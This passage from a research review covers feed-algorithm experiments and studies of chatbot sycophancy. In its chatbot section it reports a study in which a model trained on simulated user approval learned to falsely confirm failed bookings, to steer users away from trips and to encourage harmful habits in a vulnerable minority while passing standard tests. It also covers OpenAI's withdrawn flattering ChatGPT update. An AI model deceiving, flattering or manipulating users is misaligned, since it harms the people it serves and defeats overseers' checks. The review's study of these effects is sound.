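Compared with balanced recommendations, the slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. If people had picked at random, the slant would have produced a difference of about 12 points.

Their opinions mostly stayed the same. The researchers scored these from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and had enough participants to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question. Slanted recommendations had a statistically clear effect in only two cases, both in the third experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right.

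The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become more extreme with each video. The researchers chose every video in a sequence on the minimum wage, which became increasingly extreme for some people and stayed equally extreme throughout for others. The increasingly extreme sequence had no more effect on opinions than the constant one. Real recommendations in the researchers' data did not get more extreme, and those that followed extreme videos were slightly more moderate.

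These null results are informative partly because the same experiments did detect persuasion. Moderates who started with a conservative video and then got slanted recommendations ended up somewhat more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. The political side of the videos also had an effect in the fourth experiment.

But the slanted system was a weak treatment. People made at most four choices, so a difference of 12 percentage points amounts to about half a video per person. Liu and colleagues point out that many persuasion experiments are much shorter, with a median exposure of 101 seconds in a set they reviewed. Those experiments usually compare people who see a message with people who don't, whereas here both groups watched videos on the same subject, in slightly different mixes.

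The researchers say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or on a small group of susceptible people. The recommendations in their study also ignored each person's viewing history. They cite a longer study of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which encouraging more balanced news consumption changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

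### Do the results conflict?

| Study | Platform and period | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | 3 months | None significant |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative, no change in feelings about parties |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | None significant |
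| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | Feelings about the other party 2.1 points warmer or 2.5 points colder |
| Liu and colleagues | Copy of YouTube, 2021–2024 | More one-sided recommendations | 23 minutes | Mostly none, two small shifts to the right |

The two experiments that switched an algorithm off agree with each other, although they used different platforms in different years. They appear to conflict with the two studies on X that found an effect. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, wrote in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025) that the re-ranking experiment appears to contradict the Meta study. Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies online networks at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks the re-ranking experiment helps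 reconcile the mixed evidence. He thinks changing how much hostility people see has a measurable effect, even though changing whose politics they see often does little.

Quattrociocchi's reading fits most of the results. Replacing a whole feed changes many things, and their effects may partly cancel out. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less uncivil content but more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. Still, if hostility matters as much as he suggests, halving uncivil content for three months might have been expected to have some effect on how people felt about the other party. Perhaps much of that content was unrelated to the parties, or the effect of hostile posts wears off as people get used to them. Re-ranking hostile posts for several months could test the second possibility.

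Affective polarisation didn't change in the seven-week experiment on X either, although opinions did. The questions about Trump and Ukraine concerned events that were still unfolding, and a few persuasive posts might well change a person's mind about those. The experiment with a copy of YouTube was much shorter and used long-running debates about guns and the minimum wage.

The feeds changed behaviour more consistently than attitudes. People used Facebook and Instagram less without the algorithm, and on the copy of YouTube they watched more of whatever the site recommended. On X, the feed changed which accounts they followed.

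All these participants were American, and most of the experiments took place near an election or during heated political arguments. In 2023, X's feed promoted conservative posts slightly more than liberal ones. Quattrociocchi expects that the same kind of ranking could favour a different side in a country where other material attracts the most engagement.

### Opinions, tastes and aims

A feed could change someone's opinions on current events without changing their tastes or values. Suppose someone has always wanted safe streets, and a new feed shows them more posts about crime. They may come to believe that crime is rising and want the government to prioritise it over healthcare, even though they care about safety as much as before. The survey questions on X could not separate a change in beliefs from a change in values.

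The new follows are similarly ambiguous, because some people may have developed a taste for conservative activists' posts, while others may have already had that taste and simply found accounts that suited it.

None of these studies shows a system trying to change anyone's attitudes or choices. Researchers made the recommendations one-sided on the copy of YouTube and decided where to put the hostile posts in the re-ranking experiment. The seven-week experiment tested X's own algorithm, but the algorithm's effect on opinions is not evidence that it was trying to change them. Quattrociocchi thinks the shift was probably a by-product of ranking for engagement, in a place and year in which conservative political posts attracted a lot of it.

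Gauthier and colleagues say that such effects depend partly on what a platform's owner prefers. The preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk, are an obvious possible explanation because he endorsed Trump, but he did so about a year after the experiment. The researchers also cite a study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the platform.

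A system could also have learned to shift opinions because doing so raised engagement, even if nobody intended it. Only X could make the comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans use to detect this. People used X more after switching to the algorithmic feed, but its more popular posts could explain the increase even if nobody's opinions had changed.

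## Do chatbots trained on user feedback shape their users' wishes?

A feed selects from existing posts, while a chatbot writes each reply for the person reading it. Chatbot users can also say what they want in ordinary words, which should give them more control. But companies train chatbots partly on users' approval, and people may approve of a reply because it helped them or because it agreed with them. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too readily.

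### Pooled ratings and personal instructions

Chatbots adapt to their users as a group when a company retrains the underlying language model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company first trains a model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover things such as accuracy, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts, as a platform sets the weights in its ranking formula.

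Chatbots also adapt to each person, using the current conversation, any instructions the person has saved and a memory of earlier conversations. This doesn't require retraining, because the software only adds text to the model's input.

A user who asks a chatbot for blunt criticism may get it in the next reply, but has almost no influence over training on feedback pooled from many users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, so one person's thumbs-up hardly counted. This training also affects how a model responds to personal details, including signs that someone is easily led.

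### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot is trained only to win users' approval. They started with a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users and rate its replies. They then trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated this several times.

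In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed with an error that users couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot reported the error. After training, the chatbot often said that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described a harmful habit and approved of replies that supported it, and the chatbot came to encourage the habit.

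Most real people would probably not reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the second test with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that minority while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Background information suggested that the minority were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report that the result didn't depend on this description.

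Training on user approval favours a chatbot that treats users differently according to what they approve of. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of sensible advice and two approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice earns 98 approvals, one that encourages everyone earns two, and one that gives each group what it approves of earns all 100. A company that looked only at average approval would see a small improvement, from 98% to 100%.

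The change was also hard to detect. When 2% of users rewarded harm, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it usually described the harmful advice as good for the user.

Adding safety examples did little to prevent the problem, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that a second model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking test, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

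The experiment shows that a model trained on approval can learn to identify and exploit a vulnerable minority of users if their ratings reward it. It doesn't show how many real people would give such ratings, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would behave. They also trained the model for its effect over up to ten turns of conversation but found no significant increase in harm, perhaps because their training method was unstable over longer conversations. Later studies have tested separate parts of the process with real people, including whether they reward agreement and how agreement affects their judgement.

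### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a ChatGPT update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had judged the update too agreeable and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April, it began restoring the previous version.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

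OpenAI's checks did not prevent the release. The results of its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The user test was a poor safeguard against a fault that pleased users, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal.

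This case is the best evidence from a deployed product, but OpenAI did not publish a comparison between the full update and the same update without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The faulty version was in general use for only a few days, and the company reported nothing about whether it changed what users wanted.

OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help when users tire of flattery or make a bad decision because of it, but training for long-term satisfaction can also reward a system for changing what satisfies people.

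### Agreement and judgement

Sycophancy extends beyond one faulty update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test included posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In the posts the researchers chose, the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

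The same researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Afterwards, those who talked to the agreeable version felt more in the right than the others did, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points.

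It is hard to say how much of this difference comes from the agreeable chatbot making people more stubborn and how much from the disapproving one making them more contrite, because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version. They left it out because people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots in a supplementary experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person than those who had used the neutral one, and no worse at taking that person's perspective.

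*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compares decisions made with and without a chatbot. In the study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to send to a stranger or how much to invest in shares. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chatbot, after talking to one instructed to imitate ordinary ChatGPT, or after talking to a more sycophantic version. If agreement pushes people further in the direction they already favour, those who leaned opposite ways should end up further apart.

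| | Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between people leaning opposite ways |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 SD |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 SD |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 SD |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still brought people's views closer together. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% expected the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned from the arguments and facts in the replies and allowed for the slant. Answers to questions with a correct solution became slightly more accurate, which supports this explanation. With the more sycophantic version, the gap between people's views was statistically indistinguishable from the gap without a chatbot.

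These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, since in both studies a more agreeable chatbot left people closer to where they had started than a less agreeable one did. But an agreeable adviser may still be better than none, at least for impersonal decisions about money and probability. Someone who wants to hear that a break-up was their partner's fault may correct less for the chatbot's tendency to agree.

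### How much agreement do people want?

People generally rate agreeable chatbots higher. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on real conflicts, people rated the agreeable replies about 9% higher for quality and were about 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. That willingness was self-reported, and the researchers did not track whether people came back.

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a similar experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those with a validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to return, while those with a challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. A popular chatbot with its ordinary settings had about the same effect as the validating one.

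Evidence suggests a limit to how sycophantic chatbots become when they are trained on users' approval. Such training could make each version more sycophantic than the last if people always preferred more agreement, but Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance had shown no significant upward trend since 2024.

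Chatbots may therefore already be about as agreeable as most people like. If so, companies have less incentive to make them more agreeable, but risk lower ratings by making them less so. The withdrawn update shows that a company can make a chatbot too agreeable. None of these experiments retrained a chatbot on its participants' ratings, so they test the effects of agreement but not the whole feedback loop.

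### Three weeks of personal advice

A three-week trial that Ibrahim and colleagues ran with 1,364 Americans comes closer to testing whether chatbots change what people want, which is different from making them surer about one argument. Participants discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions, and a further group used no chatbot. The researchers chose dilemmas in which uncritical support might be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

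People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to a chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Participants were rating the particular chatbot they had used, so the difference may reflect how pleasant they found it rather than a shift in their preferences. The difference also appeared early and persisted, whereas it would probably have grown if tastes had been changing gradually.

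People in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those in the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others. The researchers suggest that being easily understood by a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. If so, the chatbot changed what people expect from others, which is close to changing what they want. But the difference is small and came from an exploratory measure, and we can't tell from the trial whether it would grow, or whether it would fade once people stopped using the chatbot.

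The effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI. This doesn't contradict the simulation in which a model exploited a vulnerable 2% of users, because in this study everyone in a group had a chatbot with the same instructions, and the chatbots weren't trained on participants' ratings.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A sycophantic chatbot supports whatever view the user already has, whereas a writing assistant with a fixed slant could move many people towards the same view. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. The assistant's slant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Most participants did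 not notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), with two experiments involving 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, by about half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

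In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci said the team was surprised that neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards reduced the shift in their opinions. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also had more effect than reading ready-made arguments. The researchers' explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing the biased view in their own text. Self-persuasion may not fully explain the effect, because opinions reportedly moved even among people who did not accept the suggestions.

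The researchers deliberately biased the assistants in these experiments. The results show that a biased assistant can influence opinions, but not that training on user approval would produce such a bias. If anything, such training would seem to favour suggestions that match what each writer already thinks. Participants also answered the surveys straight after writing, so the shift in their opinions may have been temporary, as with the predicted ratings that moved people's own ratings closer to the predictions.

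### Approval compared with watch time

A thumbs-up is more deliberate than watch time, but people can usually judge only how a reply seems when they read it. The users in the booking simulation approved of a false confirmation because they didn't know it was false. Someone whose chatbot supports their quitting a job may rate the reply months before finding out whether it was good advice.

Expressing wishes in words also has a drawback, because people who ask a chatbot for help can reveal in the same sentence which answer they would like to hear. A feed has to infer a person's leanings from behaviour, whereas people often tell a chatbot theirs in the first message. In the experiment on 30 decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's stated leaning.

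A chatbot also has more room than a feed to influence people, because it composes text. A feed can show a good argument for a user's plan only if it has received one, but a chatbot can write one for almost any plan. It can also write the case against the plan, and asking for that takes the user only one more sentence.

### Can users ask for less agreement?

Instructions can make a large difference. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model different standing instructions and measured how often it agreed with opinions users expressed. Each question had two possible answers, so a model that ignored the user's opinion would agree about half the time. They also measured how often it answered factual questions correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

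| Instruction | Agreed with the user's opinion | Correct after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Accuracy was about the same with all three when nobody challenged the answers, so the instructions mainly changed how the model responded to pressure. Lee also reports a simulation at Georgia Tech in which one instruction not to simply agree reduced replies that affirmed a user's delusions by 73.8%. Researchers wrote the instructions in both cases, and users' own requests might be vaguer or less effective.

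People may not like a chatbot that puts accuracy first. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with a chatbot. Those who used the accuracy-first version rated their satisfaction with it at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and they trusted it less. Both groups changed their opinions in just over a third of discussions, but people's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first chatbot, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. In a separate experiment, 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails, and the final drafts were about equally good with either version.

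Offering a choice of styles doesn't solve this. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then pick one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected if all were equally popular. People who picked it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. The researchers conclude that companies will mainly have to change the models themselves.

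Users also have to notice that a chatbot is agreeing too readily before they can correct it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Users who believe a chatbot's opinion is impartial have no reason to ask for a less agreeable one.

Accuracy and approval may conflict partly because of tone. The accuracy-first chatbot was meant to be respectful, but people rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it. An experiment that varied the two separately could show whether people would accept more disagreement from a warmer chatbot.
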